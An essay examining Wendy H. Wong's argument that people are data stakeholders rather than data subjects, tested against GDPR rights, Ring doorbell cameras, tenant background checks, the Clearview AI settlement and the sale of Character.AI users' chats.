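# Wendy H. Wong's argument that people are data stakeholders, not data subjects

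## The argument: how co-created data give people a stake

"Data stakeholder" is the political scientist Wendy H. Wong's term for a person with a right to take part in deciding how companies, governments and other organisations collect and use data about people. She proposes it to replace "data subject", the European Union's legal term for the person the data are about. Wong argues that such data are co-created by the people they describe and those who record them. For example, a record of someone's walk to work exists only because that person walked and somebody else chose to record it. Wong argues that neither party therefore has a full claim to the record, and that the walker should have a say in what happens to it.

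Wong set out the stakeholder argument in *We, the Data* (MIT Press, 2023), which won the 2024 Balsillie Prize for Public Policy. She teaches at the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus and studies human rights and the non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaign for them. Her two earlier books, *Internal Affairs* (2012) and *The Authority Trap* (2017, with Sarah S. Stroup), are about NGOs.

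### Datafication and stickiness

Wong (2023), in *We, the Data*, uses "datafication" to mean recording, analysing and archiving everyday activities as digital data. The organisations that do this are data collectors, and the people whose activities they record are data sources. Collectors include large technology companies, much smaller firms, public bodies, and brokers who buy and sell data. Wong thinks datafication differs from earlier transformations of society, such as railways and electrification, because it reaches each person individually, by recording nearly everything that person does in a day. In an interview published with the book by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute (*We, the Data*, 2023), she dates the surge in datafication to the mid-2000s, around when smartphones spread and Google began to track its users' behaviour.

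Wong calls the resulting data "sticky", like gum on a shoe, and gives four reasons. First, the data are mundane. They record things like heartbeats, search terms and bus journeys, which people can hardly give up to avoid being recorded. Second, they are effectively permanent. A collector may delete its copy, but the person cannot know who else holds one, so Wong, in her own summary of *We, the Data*, calls data immortal "for all intents and purposes". Third, they are linked, since collectors pool, sell and recombine their data sets. Poon (2024), reviewing the book in *On data's 'practical immortality'*, quotes Wong citing 2016 research that identified people from the location data of as few as two apps. Fourth, they are co-created, because data exist only if a person acts and a collector wants a record of the act.

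Co-creation fits a little awkwardly with the other features in this list. Mundanity, permanence and linkage all help explain why people cannot get rid of data, whereas co-creation describes how data originate and implies nothing about how long they last. A shopkeeper's count of the day's customers is as co-created as a credit file, even if it is wiped every evening. Wong nevertheless told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that co-creation may be the stickiest feature of all, because it leaves data with "no clear owner" even where the harm is clear. People who cannot show that a record belongs to them have one fewer argument for having it deleted.

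### What a data subject already has

Wong wants to replace the legal term "data subject". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, whom it calls the data subject. A person can be identified indirectly, for example through location data or an online identifier. The definition applies no matter who produced the information, so a person described in a neighbour's written complaint is a data subject even if they did nothing to prompt it.

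Data subjects have rights against the "controller", the GDPR's word for whoever decides the purposes and means of processing, and so roughly Wong's data collector. The right of access lets a person find out whether a controller holds data about them, get a copy, and learn what the data are for and who has received them. The right to erasure lets a person demand deletion on certain grounds, such as that the controller no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal duties to keep records. The right to object applies where a controller relies on the public interest or its own "legitimate interests" to justify processing. The controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If the person objects to direct marketing, the controller must always stop using their data for it.

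Wong objects mainly to the word "subject." To a political scientist, a subject is someone who lives under rules but, unlike a citizen, has no part in making them. She said in *Does privacy exist anymore?*, a podcast interview from The Creative Process, that the term makes data collection seem like something that happens to people and that they cannot prevent.

### From subject to stakeholder

Her argument for a different word goes roughly like this:

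1. A record of human activity needs someone who acts and someone who records.
2. So neither of them has a full claim to the record.
3. "Subject" leaves out what the person who acts contributed, and suggests someone whom others rule without a voice.
4. "Citizen" would be better, since citizens help to make and administer rules. But citizenship is a relation to a state. States have ceded the lead on datafication to large technology companies, and nobody is a citizen of a company.
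5. Companies have shareholders, but not everyone can afford to be one.
6. Everyone does have human rights. These entitle people to make demands of those who shape their lives, companies included, and so everyone can be a stakeholder.

Wong wants stakeholders to be "participants in rewriting the terms and conditions" on which collectors use data about people. That role does not give them ownership or a veto. She thinks people should not block all data sharing, because social, economic and political systems depend to some extent on information about their members.

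The proposal is also strategic. Wong concluded from her work on NGOs that global campaigns do best when they repeat one clear demand everywhere, and she offers stakeholdership as a focal point for people who have little bargaining power individually. A slogan can serve that purpose even if the argument for it has gaps, but the gaps start to matter when a company asks why it owes anyone a say in its decisions.

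### Four values, and the trouble with privacy

When Wong writes about human rights, she mainly means four values behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, rather than the long list of particular rights in international treaties. René Cassin, one of the declaration's drafters, pictured it as the portico of a temple, with liberty, dignity, equality and brotherhood at its base. Wong renames liberty "autonomy" and brotherhood "community". Autonomy means making choices and acting on them freely. Dignity is a person's worth, both as the person feels it and as others treat them. Equality combines freedom from discrimination with a certain baseline of treatment, and community concerns sociability and membership. She doubts that anyone can reduce the four to simple definitions. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that she prefers them to a list of rights because the effect of data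 on any particular right may change as AI advances, and she wanted something more durable. She used the same values to frame a lecture two years later, the Munk School's *We, The Data* (2025).

Datafication affects autonomy, dignity, equality and community. Companies build profiles to steer people towards particular outcomes, which challenges their autonomy, as Wong told UBC Okanagan's news service. Dignity suffers when nobody can foresee what others will do with a permanent record. Wong's example is a chatbot that imitates a dead person. While alive, people talk differently to the police and to their friends, but a chatbot built from everything they left behind takes that discretion away. The imbalance between the people data come from and those who collect them is a problem of equality. Algorithms also weaken community by sorting people into groups that they did not choose and mostly do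 not know about, which makes it hard to organise because they cannot identify the other members.

Wong thinks privacy is too narrow a frame for the problems of data collection. One of her reasons is tactical. Many people answer "So what?" to arguments about privacy because they believe they have nothing to hide. She also thinks privacy fits the data poorly. Everyone in the street can see a person's face, so it is strange to defend it as private. Collectors also usually want records of millions of people, to predict what people of a certain kind will do, and keeping one record confidential does not prevent that prediction. Finally, the collecting itself can be the wrong. Wong told The Creative Process that a collector that has violated someone's autonomy and dignity cannot fix that "by making it private".

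These are good arguments against privacy as secrecy, but many privacy lawyers gave up that definition some time ago. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, hold that data privacy is more about power than control, and they trace a shift in the field from the individual to the group. Their understanding of privacy already covers much of what Wong wants.

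### How much does co-creation prove?

The argument most needs testing where it moves from making a record to having a claim on it. People help cause many records without gaining any claim to them, so the fact that a record needs two parties does not show that each has a partial claim to it, let alone a right to help govern it. Footage of a burglary needs the burglar as much as the camera's owner, but it would be odd to give the burglar a say over it for that reason. A portrait photograph needs a sitter, yet copyright usually goes to the photographer alone.

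A person can also have a stake in a record without helping to make it. As Kaminski and Malgieri point out, a person who sends DNA to a testing company also exposes family members. If a woman sends in her sample, her brother has nearly as strong an interest as she does in what the company does next, even though he did nothing. If stakes came only from co-creation, he would have none. The GDPR's definition of personal data handles this case better because it covers information that relates to a person, whether or not that person helped to produce it.

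For data about people, Wong favours data minimisation, the rule that collectors should gather only what they need. When The Creative Process asked her about climate science, she was unsure that the rule should apply there, and she praised the samples that researchers had drawn from a lake in Ontario. The commuter is owed a hearing and the lake is not, because only the commuter has rights. This distinction depends on the human rights premise.

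So Wong's argument seems to depend mostly on the human rights premise. In the interview, though, she said that people are stakeholders "for the reason that data cannot be created without us", which makes co-creation sufficient for having a stake. The book makes the better argument, that human rights make everyone a stakeholder in the world and that each person has a stake in datafication because it is so pervasive.

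Co-creation still counts against claims of sole ownership. If a collector claims data as its own because it produced them, one can reply that it had somebody else's help. The same reply applies to a person who speaks of "my data" and wants to sell them. Al Akbar (2026), in *Kolonisasi Kewargaan Digital* ("The colonisation of digital citizenship"), an Indonesian review of the book, reports that Wong criticises privacy, property and the "right to be forgotten" for overlooking that data are relational and collective. The criticism is sound for property, but it has less force against erasure under the GDPR, which does not require the person to own the data.

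Co-creation also draws attention to the decision to collect data. Somebody decided that an act was worth recording, and could have decided otherwise. If people are to have a say, it can begin with that decision, before the record exists. This is probably the more useful half of the idea, but it does not settle what kind of say people should get. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025), which describes AI itself as a co-created resource, argues for a right to help shape the objectives of AI systems, which goes well beyond terms and conditions for data.

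The human rights premise also has a gap, because a right not to suffer a harm does not entail a right to help make decisions. People can have a right to safe water without having a vote on how to run the waterworks. The Universal Declaration includes a right to take part in government, but only in the government of one's own country. Wong needs a further premise to get from dignity or autonomy to a say in a company's data practices. It would be something like what political theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that people seriously affected by a decision should have a part in making it. Her remark about pervasiveness comes close to this. Stating the principle openly makes the argument work much better and restores the stake of the DNA donor's brother. The argument then faces the standard difficulty with the principle, which is specifying how strongly a decision must affect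 someone and how large a part each person should get.

Su (2023), in *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights*, questions how human rights could be the main framework for problems that lie in who owns and controls technology companies, since lawyers have always conceived of rights as limits on state power. Privacy was widely discussed in the same years that companies built businesses on surveillance. Su, a law professor at Toronto, was reviewing a related book, Elizabeth Renieris's *Beyond Data*, and mentions Wong only in passing, but the worry applies to Wong's argument too. Wong anticipates some of it. She calls human rights "far from a silver bullet" and argues that people must now direct their demands at companies as well as states. She also concedes that states currently bear responsibility for human rights, while businesses need only respect them, and asks what happens if they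 don't. She does not answer Su's question about ownership, and by her own account a stakeholder is someone who does not own the company.

Most responses to the book were favourable but did not examine the concept of stickiness. Poon found the book a persuasive plea for data literacy, and the *Journal of Democracy* listed it among its favourite books of 2023. Al Akbar is more critical, arguing that Wong shows how data cling to people but does not fully explain why the tie should matter so much morally. The book supports this criticism when Wong writes that if data are sticky to humans, "humans ought also be sticky to data", meaning that nobody should treat data about people as mere objects. The sentence moves from a fact to a duty without explaining how one leads to the other.

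Al Akbar proposes to fill the gap with the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, for whom people experience the world through their bodies. On this view, a location history or a sleep record is a trace of someone's life, and data about people deserve protection because they extend a person's existence. This would supply a moral reason, but it would also create problems for Wong's position. If data are an extension of the person, it is hard to see why the collector should have any claim to them, although co-creation was supposed to give both sides a claim. Routine sharing, which Wong accepts, would also seem like giving away pieces of people.

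Al Akbar's other criticism, a political one, is that the language of individual rights may miss the collective and structural side of digital power. On this view, datafication most endangers people's capacity to act as citizens, which means arguing, associating and deciding things together. Wong insists that data are collective, which is why she resists the phrases "your data" and "my data". But she set aside the word "citizen" because nobody is a citizen of a company, and Al Akbar in effect wants to restore it. One could answer that people remain citizens of states, which can regulate companies. Stakeholdership would then be one thing for citizens to demand through ordinary politics, not a substitute for citizenship.

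### Are data subjects really voiceless?

A European data protection lawyer might find the contrast between subjects and stakeholders unfair. In the GDPR, a "subject" is the person the data are about. Unlike political subjects, that person can demand a copy of the data, have them deleted or stop their use for marketing. Kaminski and Malgieri point to further rights to contest certain automated decisions and to give one's own view, and they note that recent US laws let people refuse the sale of their data and opt out of some profiling. The GDPR also requires a controller assessing a high-risk project to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate".

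The best reply on Wong's behalf is that nearly all these rights only let a person react, alone, to a purpose that somebody else has already chosen. The person first has to know that the collector exists, and, as Renieris argues in the book that Su reviewed, people are less and less aware of who gathers data or draws inferences about them. The consultation duty comes early, but the controller judges when consultation is appropriate and need not follow the advice. So Wong is right that data subjects have little part in deciding what collectors record. But she overstates the case when she treats the term "data subject" as a mark of passivity, because Europeans enforce the rights they have through that legal status.

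Knowledge matters here too, and Wong proposes a human right to data literacy. She means understanding, rather than skill with a smartphone: people should know why devices do what they do, and how many human choices about data and assumptions lie behind an answer from ChatGPT. She would add this to the existing right to education, with libraries doing most of the teaching while schools rewrite their curricula. Kaminski's *Voices In, Voices Out* supports Wong on the need for knowledge, finding that none of the participation laws it examines adequately provides the transparency and expertise people need to use them. General education would only partly help, because someone who understands machine learning perfectly well still cannot assess a system whose owner discloses nothing about it.

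### Stakeholder or rights-holder?

Kaminski and Malgieri share most of Wong's aims but dislike the word "stakeholder." Their article surveys laws in the EU and the United States that give "impacted stakeholders" a role in governing data and AI, and ends by calling for these people to be named "rights-holders" instead. Everyone in a consultation is a stakeholder, including the vendor, the investors and the technical experts, so the term puts a person whose fundamental rights are at risk on the same level as all of them. Kaminski and Malgieri want that person's rights to take priority over technological expertise, and they observe that invoking a right also brings in the institutions behind it, such as human rights courts.

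Kaminski and Malgieri give an example of how little influence a stakeholder may have. Colorado's AI Act, as its legislature passed it in 2024, gave companies a defence against enforcement if they complied with a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. That framework recommends consulting affected communities but does not require it. If a community objected to a system during such a consultation, the company could note the objection and carry on without telling the public or lawmakers. Kaminski and Malgieri would prefer a group right to contest. If enough people challenged a system, the company would have to reassess its risks, and if very many did, a regulator could withdraw the system from use.

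Wong has two replies. First, her stakeholders are already rights-holders, because their stake comes from human rights. Second, the term "rights-holder" does not by itself convey the participation that is missing, while "stakeholder" at least suggests it. Data subjects in Europe already have rights, but Wong objects that they do not take part in the decisions.

The second reply has some merit, but Kaminski and Malgieri's proposal covers it, because the rights they want for groups include rights to take part. The first is close to a concession. If the entitlement comes from human rights, it is plainer to put the rights in the name, particularly as businesses have long used "stakeholder" for anyone a firm affects, without implying that the firm must do as they ask. But "rights-holder" fits best where a court would recognise the right, and Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledge that courts have yet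 to develop fully some of the rights that these procedures are meant to protect. Until they do, a person may have a serious interest in how a company uses data but no right that a judge would enforce, and "stakeholder" may be the more accurate word for that person.

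## Doorbell cameras, background checks and face databases

Whichever term we use, it has to give people some claim over actual records. Wong starts with video doorbells, particularly Ring, the market leader, which Amazon bought in 2018 for over $1 billion.

### The doorbell's buyer and everyone else

Wong invents a family, the Madeups, who live on a busy street near bars and shops. They buy a Ring video doorbell and like being able to greet couriers by phone and see when their fifteen-year-old twins get home. After thieves take neighbours' parcels, they widen the camera's range to film more passers-by. They also share footage on Ring's Neighbors app, a sort of online neighbourhood watch. The mother, Claire, counts fifty video doorbells on the ten-minute walk to the grocery store and realises that they mostly film children, customers of the local shops and people on their way to work. She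 wants to disable the family's camera. Her husband, Jason, answers that they are doing nothing wrong and that the twins' safety matters more. One twin points out that they would be left with a very expensive doorbell while the neighbours' cameras kept running.

In this story, the household and Ring record what the passer-by does, but only the buyer has agreed to anything. Co-creating the data gives the passer-by no stronger a claim than it gives a parcel thief, but Claire's point is about effects. Fifty cameras together can track someone's movements, and some people cannot reach the bus without passing them. Each purchase may be reasonable, but, as Wong says, private decisions to install doorbells have collective effects. The sceptical twin is therefore right that one household cannot solve the problem. Passers-by need a say in the rules for all the doorbells, which means making a claim against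 Ring or petitioning a legislature.

Police also want the footage. When Wong was writing, Ring had partnered with at least 1,800 US law enforcement agencies. These partnerships had involved free doorbells, promotion of the Neighbors app, maps of Ring users and a portal for asking owners for video without a warrant. After criticism, Ring made police post their requests publicly in the app from 2021. It later dropped the request tool, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed in *Ring Announces It Will No Longer Facilitate Police Requests* (2024). Police requests returned in 2025 through a partnership with Axon, a supplier of police equipment. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, said that police would need an active case number and that owners could decline (WBUR, 2025).

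The current rules protect the owner's choice quite carefully. According to Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests*, a police or fire department must post the details of the incident, the time period and a map. Owners in the area have 60 days to send video or ignore the request, and the department does not learn who ignored it. Owners cannot withdraw a clip after sending it. Police who want video from Ring itself need a search warrant, except in emergencies involving imminent danger of death or serious injury, and Ring normally notifies the account owner. The people in the video have no comparable role, and nothing in these rules requires anyone to ask or tell them. The closest the system comes to consulting them is letting Neighbors app users without a camera comment under a request.

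Face recognition widens the gap between owners and passers-by. Ring's *Familiar Faces* describes a feature that lets an alert read "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". The feature is off by default, and only the account owner can manage it. Once it is on, the camera adds each face it sees clearly to a library, and Ring deletes an unnamed face after 30 days without another sighting. The owner can delete a face sooner, but the camera will add that person again on their next visit. EFF argues that the camera has to make a faceprint, a numerical template of a face, of everyone who comes into view, and that Amazon cannot get consent from all of them. When EFF asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone besides camera owners, Ring (2025) pointed to its customers' duty to follow the law, including any law that requires consent. But a household can hardly get a courier's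 consent before the camera has seen the courier's face.

Ring also told EFF that it does not train its models on this face data and has no technical way to find every camera that has detected a given person. If that is true, Claire's fifty doorbells do not yet form a single searchable record. But that depends on Ring's decisions, and the people walking past have no say in them.

Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature* reports that Charles Sigwalt of Virginia filed a proposed nationwide class action in June 2026, having visited friends and relatives who had the feature switched on. His claims include negligence and breaches of Virginia's consumer protection and computer crime laws. Kimery's (2026) *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* reports that the companies replied in September that the plaintiffs had not shown that their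 own faces were processed. The companies also argued that broad state laws cannot create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise.

The first of those replies points to a practical problem for the visitor. The library belongs to the camera's owner, so a visitor has no easy way to find out whether their face is in it. European data subjects have a right of access meant for this sort of problem. As for what lawmakers have authorised, Ring does not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas, Quebec or Portland, Oregon, because of legislation there. Passers-by in those places have the protection Claire wanted because their elected representatives passed laws, which supports Al Akbar's view that Wong gave up too quickly on the word "citizen".

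### Two women and their background checks

A doorbell camera usually has only a slight effect on any one person, but a background check can lead to someone losing a home. Wong describes Rafaela Aldaco, a single mother of two who went to collect an apartment key from a housing programme and learned that it had changed its decision. RentGrow, a company that screens tenants for landlords, had reported a battery conviction from when she was eighteen. Wong writes that the courts had expunged, or officially removed, the conviction, but that it remained in other databases. Aldaco sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the federal law on companies that compile reports about people, and lost.

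Wong seems to be mistaken about the expungement. "The record was never expunged," according to *Seventh Circuit Rules That Conviction Under the FCRA Is Defined by Federal Law* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2019). In the appeal court's opinion in *Aldaco v. RentGrow, Inc.*, Easterbrook (2019) explains that Aldaco pleaded guilty in 1996 and received six months' supervision, which Illinois uses as an alternative to an ordinary sentence. The state court dismissed the charge after she completed the supervision, but the record remained.

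Nineteen years later, Aldaco agreed to a background check as part of her application. When the check found the battery case, she protested, falsely saying that the record was not hers, according to the Seventh Circuit. She did not mention the report's actual mistake, which was listing her supervision as sixty months instead of six. RentGrow had its sources confirm that the record was hers, then closed the dispute. The FCRA bars companies from reporting arrests more than seven years old but lets them report convictions of any age, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary of *Aldaco v. RentGrow, Inc.* The lawsuit therefore depended on whether Aldaco had a conviction. The court held that federal law, not Illinois law, defines "conviction" and that her guilty plea counted as one.

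Samantha Johnson was looking for an apartment in Oregon in 2018 when, Wong writes, automated reports linked her to burglary and domestic assault in Minnesota, drug dealing in Kentucky and a long list of other offences. She had committed none of them. The software had merged her records with those of five other women, one of whom was in jail at the time. Johnson convinced a landlord of the mistake in person and got a place to live.

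Wong takes the contrast to show that data stick to people unevenly, depending on things like race, class and the ability to get a hearing. That may well be true in general, but these two cases differ in a simpler way. Johnson's report was false, while Aldaco's was true apart from the length of her sentence. The two therefore needed different remedies, and none of ownership, privacy or erasure would have worked for both.

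Data ownership would have helped neither woman much. Scassa (2018), in *Data Ownership*, notes that owners of data can restrict access or charge for it, and argues that any ownership right would need exceptions for the public interest. Criminal convictions are an obvious candidate, since the victim, the courts and the public all have an interest in them. Johnson would have had nothing to own, because other people had committed the offences in her report.

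Privacy, in the sense of confidentiality, does little better. Aldaco had consented to the check, although she would presumably have lost the apartment by refusing, too. The report on Johnson attached other people's histories to her name, which harmed her without revealing any of her secrets.

Erasure might have helped Aldaco, but only if an Illinois court had first granted it. Community Legal Services of Philadelphia advises that a screening company may breach the FCRA if it reports an expunged case when it should have known about the expungement, for instance because fresh data or courthouse records would have shown it. Even then, the person may find out about the old copy only after losing the apartment. Johnson could not demand that anyone erase five other women's records, and deleting one bad report would not have stopped the matching software from producing another. She needed a better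 matching rule in the first place, such as one requiring a date of birth as well as a name, and then a correction once the report was wrong.

Johnson's case is also a problem for the co-creation theory. She committed none of the offences and did nothing that led anyone to record them, so on that theory the other five women have a stake in the records and she has almost none. But she was the one who could have lost a home over them. Like the DNA donor's brother, she has a claim because the records affect her.

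A say in the rules would help in a case like Johnson's, since tenants could press screening companies for stricter matching before anyone was wrongly matched. It would add less in Aldaco's case, because Congress made the rule that hurt her, which lets companies report convictions indefinitely, and she could already seek to change it as a voter.

### Clearview AI: a share without a say

Clearview AI sells face recognition to the police. National Law Review reports that the company built a database of more than 60 billion images by scraping, or automatically copying, photographs from social media, news websites and other public pages. An officer uploads a picture of someone and gets back possible matches.

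Wong's model of one source and one collector is too simple for Clearview's database. One person may appear in a photograph that a second person took and a third posted online, where Clearview copied it. Copyright rarely helps the person pictured, and Scassa points out that it is an open question whether extracting a faceprint from a photograph copies anything copyright protects. Claims based on secrecy don't help either, because the pictures were already public. The people suing Clearview relied instead on Illinois's biometric information law and other state laws.

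In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the people in the class action a 23% stake in Clearview. The class included "virtually any individual whose face had been posted on the internet", according to a court memo quoted in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. The lawyers settled for equity because Clearview had little money after government contracts and investors' capital dried up during the case. In a bankruptcy, several other creditors would also have come before the class. The class could be paid if Clearview floated on the stock market or went into liquidation. A court-appointed "settlement master" could also sell the stake or demand cash, as Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Privacy Equity Deal Could Collapse on Process Issue* (2026) explains. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, calls this a "future stakes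 settlement", in which a company that cannot pay damages gives the class equity and the class gives up all its claims.

The deal was an ingenious way to compensate people, but it left Clearview free to keep using their faces. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that represented two objectors, argued that it effectively made class members endorse the activity they had sued over. A bipartisan coalition of states also objected. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports their view that if Clearview was not ordered to stop, it should at least have had to let everyone in the nationwide class opt out. The stake could also work against class members' original aim, since it would gain value as Clearview sold more searches of their faces.

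Wong passes over shareholding because not everyone can afford shares. The Clearview deal would have removed that obstacle for almost anyone with a face online, but they would still have had no control over what the company did with their pictures. The price of shares is therefore not the main reason to want an alternative to shareholding. By contrast, a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union did restrict how Clearview used the data. It barred Clearview from selling the database to private-sector organisations, as Biometric Update notes.

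In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out the equity settlement and sent the case back. According to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*, the judges found "no inherent substantive problems" with the equity stake or with the lack of an order restraining Clearview, but they objected to how the lawyers had reached the deal. Members of certain state groups stood to get several shares each, while people who belonged only to the nationwide class would get one. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (2026) adds that none of the eight original class representatives had agreed to the settlement. The lead lawyers replaced them with four others, all from the favoured groups, so nobody represented the people who belonged only to the nationwide class. The ruling requires proper representation when lawyers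 divide up the money, but it doesn't give people a say over how their faces are used.

### Would shared claims block useful records?

Footage of strangers is sometimes valuable. After a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, Providence police asked Ring owners for footage. Ring (2026) says that seven neighbours sent 168 videos within hours, and that one video revealed a new witness, which helped police identify the suspect's car. Ring has an interest in telling this story, but it illustrates the objection. If everyone in a video had needed to agree before its owner could share it, the suspect would have refused, and nobody could have traced the others in time.

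Wong accepts that some sharing is necessary. In her opening chapter, she calls for a balance between data collectors and sources but gives no rule for striking one. Much of the difficulty goes away if people have a say over general terms rather than individual clips. They could help decide how long Ring keeps unnamed faces, whether it scans visitors at all and what police must show before they ask for video, but nobody who appeared in a video could veto its use. In Ring's account of the Brown case, the neighbours sent ordinary video and face recognition played no part, so a rule against scanning visitors' faces would not obviously have hindered the police. Scassa's point about ownership also applies here, since a stake, like a property right, can have exceptions for the public interest.

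General terms still have to favour some stakeholders over others. Jason and Claire both have a stake in the doorbells on their street but want opposite things. A landlord's other tenants may want to know about a neighbour's conviction for battery, even an old one. One reasonable test would be how badly a practice affects each person and how easily that person could avoid it. By that test, a pedestrian who must pass fifty cameras to catch a bus has a stronger claim than an owner who would only lose alerts with names in them. An owner who wants plain footage of the front step also has a good claim, and a narrower camera angle might satisfy both the owner and the pedestrian. But somebody would have to apply the test, and on a street like the Madeups', many of the people with the strongest claims do not live there.

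## AI companies: training on people's words and selling their chats

Chatbot companies also hold records about people who never agreed to it, because users write to chatbots about their friends, relatives and colleagues. The companies can use those records to build new systems. Wong thinks the way to hold the companies to account is to regulate the data.

### Why Wong would start with data

Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that AI needs computing power, algorithms and data. Algorithms learn from data, so limiting what a company may collect also limits what it can build. "If we regulate data, we're effectively regulating algorithms," she said. She concluded that people don't need "accountability in the same way from these black boxes" and should put social and political constraints on how companies collect and use data.

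Lawmakers could follow this advice without understanding how a model works inside. A ban on recording children's conversations, for example, would still apply however a company's engineers changed their models. Wong also complained that the US government was asking AI companies to define AI, although they have a financial interest in the definition. She kept to this approach in a 2025 lecture at the Munk School, where she argued that AI regulation must focus on how ubiquitous data have become in human life. "Don't Forget That There Are People in the Data", published that year in the journal *Critical AI*, is her reply to the language-model researcher Samuel Bowman.

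Data affect what a model does. According to UBC Magazine's *Code of ethics*, someone who asks a chatbot for a picture of breakfast is far more likely to get bacon and eggs than fried noodles and rice porridge, because Western and English-language material has a privileged place in the data. Vered Shwartz, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, is trying to correct this by collecting images from 60 cultures. Her remedy is a little awkward for Wong, who also wants data minimisation, because the obvious way to fix a model trained on too little data about some people's lives is to collect more.

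Minimisation also does little to restrain an AI company that sets its own purposes, because the rule lets a collector keep whatever its purpose requires. A company needs a question about a recipe for only a few seconds in order to answer it, but it can say that it needs every conversation it has ever recorded to improve its next language model. If users had a say in the purposes, the same rule could be quite strict.

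Wong takes her model for handling data about people from university research. Before she could interview NGO staff, she told The Creative Process, she had to go through "a very onerous ethical process". She had to plan how to secure consent, how people could "de-consent", even halfway through an interview, and how to protect the data. She also had to consider what might happen to people if the data got out. She doesn't think the creators of AI give the same attention to the humanity in their data.

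The comparison with university research works best on timing, because an ethics committee reviews a project before the first interview. The committee's members also do not profit from the study. The comparison works less well on withdrawal. A researcher can remove one person's transcript from a folder, but people usually cannot withdraw once the findings are published, and a trained model is more like published findings than a folder of transcripts.

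In a 2023 article in *The Globe and Mail*, noted in UBC News' *Putting AI on pause gives us time to regroup around human rights*, Wong also proposed pausing AI development to address its effects on human rights. A pause stops work on a system regardless of what data went into it, so she was not relying on data rules alone at that point.

### Nadia's messages about Owen

Suppose Nadia, who lives in a village in Ireland, asks a chatbot how to help her friend Owen, who has been drinking heavily since he lost his job at the village's only bakery. The company stores the conversation, trains its next model on it, releases the model and later sells the business. Nadia and Owen are both data subjects under the GDPR, because mentioning the bakery is enough to identify him. The table compares what they can request as data subjects with what they could demand as stakeholders.

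| Stage | Data subject's request | Stakeholder's demand | Whose demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A copy of the data and, on certain grounds, deletion | The company collects only what it needs | Wong's |
| Training | An objection, if the company relies on its legitimate interests; it can refuse on compelling grounds | Consent before training and a way to withdraw | Inferred from Wong's research comparison |
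| Release | Correction or erasure of personal data that the model reveals | Tests for leaked personal details before release, with published results | Inferred |
| Sale | The same requests, now to the buyer | A say in the terms of sale, and promises that bind the buyer | Inferred from Wong's call to rewrite terms and conditions |

Owen is unlikely to use his rights, because he does not know the conversation exists. If he did ask for a copy, the company would have to find him in Nadia's messages and show him what she wrote in confidence. The GDPR limits the right to a copy where it would harm other people's rights, so the company might refuse. Nadia can consent to the company training on her words, but doing so also gives away Owen's story.

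The company could avoid both difficulties by agreeing to a general rule against training on conversations about a third person's health. This would protect Owen without exposing Nadia. Owen has a stake in the rule because it affects him, even though he wrote none of the conversation.

### What deletion can reach

Deletion gets much harder once a model has been trained. Training on Nadia's messages makes small adjustments to an enormous set of numbers, and each number reflects many texts, so an engineer has no entry for Owen to remove. The model may still be able to reproduce details about him.

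Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, points out that deleting conversations does not prove that a model no longer contains them, and cites a warning from European data protection authorities that people can sometimes recover personal information from a model. The company could train a new model without the messages, but that is expensive. Researchers are working on cheaper "unlearning" methods, but it is hard to show that these remove the information rather than just make it harder to find.

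Regulators can also use a blunter remedy and make a company destroy its model. Jones describes a 2022 order that required WW International and Kurbo to destroy any models built with personal information that the Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, imposed a similar requirement on Everalbum over biometric data from its photo app. Jones adds that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, considers deleting the model a possible response when a company has used personal data unlawfully.

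A regulator is unlikely to destroy a model with millions of users because Owen objects to the use of one conversation, and may have no grounds to if the training was lawful. Owen and Nadia therefore need a say before training starts, as research ethics requires for participants in a study, even if they cannot withdraw later in the same way.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 to let people create chatbot characters and talk to them. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its business up for sale, including users' private chats. It had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Some had confided in "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating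 disorders and suicidal thoughts. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chats came with users' profiles and IP addresses, plus risk scores for people the company had flagged.

It was unclear what these users had agreed to. Constantin notes that the privacy policy included the sentence "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" because it suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories. The office also said that when users asked a chatbot whether their conversations were private, it answered that it would share nothing "unless you give the okay." A university ethics committee would not accept consent on these terms.

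In November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a one-day-old company that offered $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains that the contract called for a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for after that.

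The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. It covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The states argued that the buyer would not have to follow the privacy policy or honour deletion requests. They also asked the judge to exclude from it certain sensitive data and the models trained on them, Jones reports.

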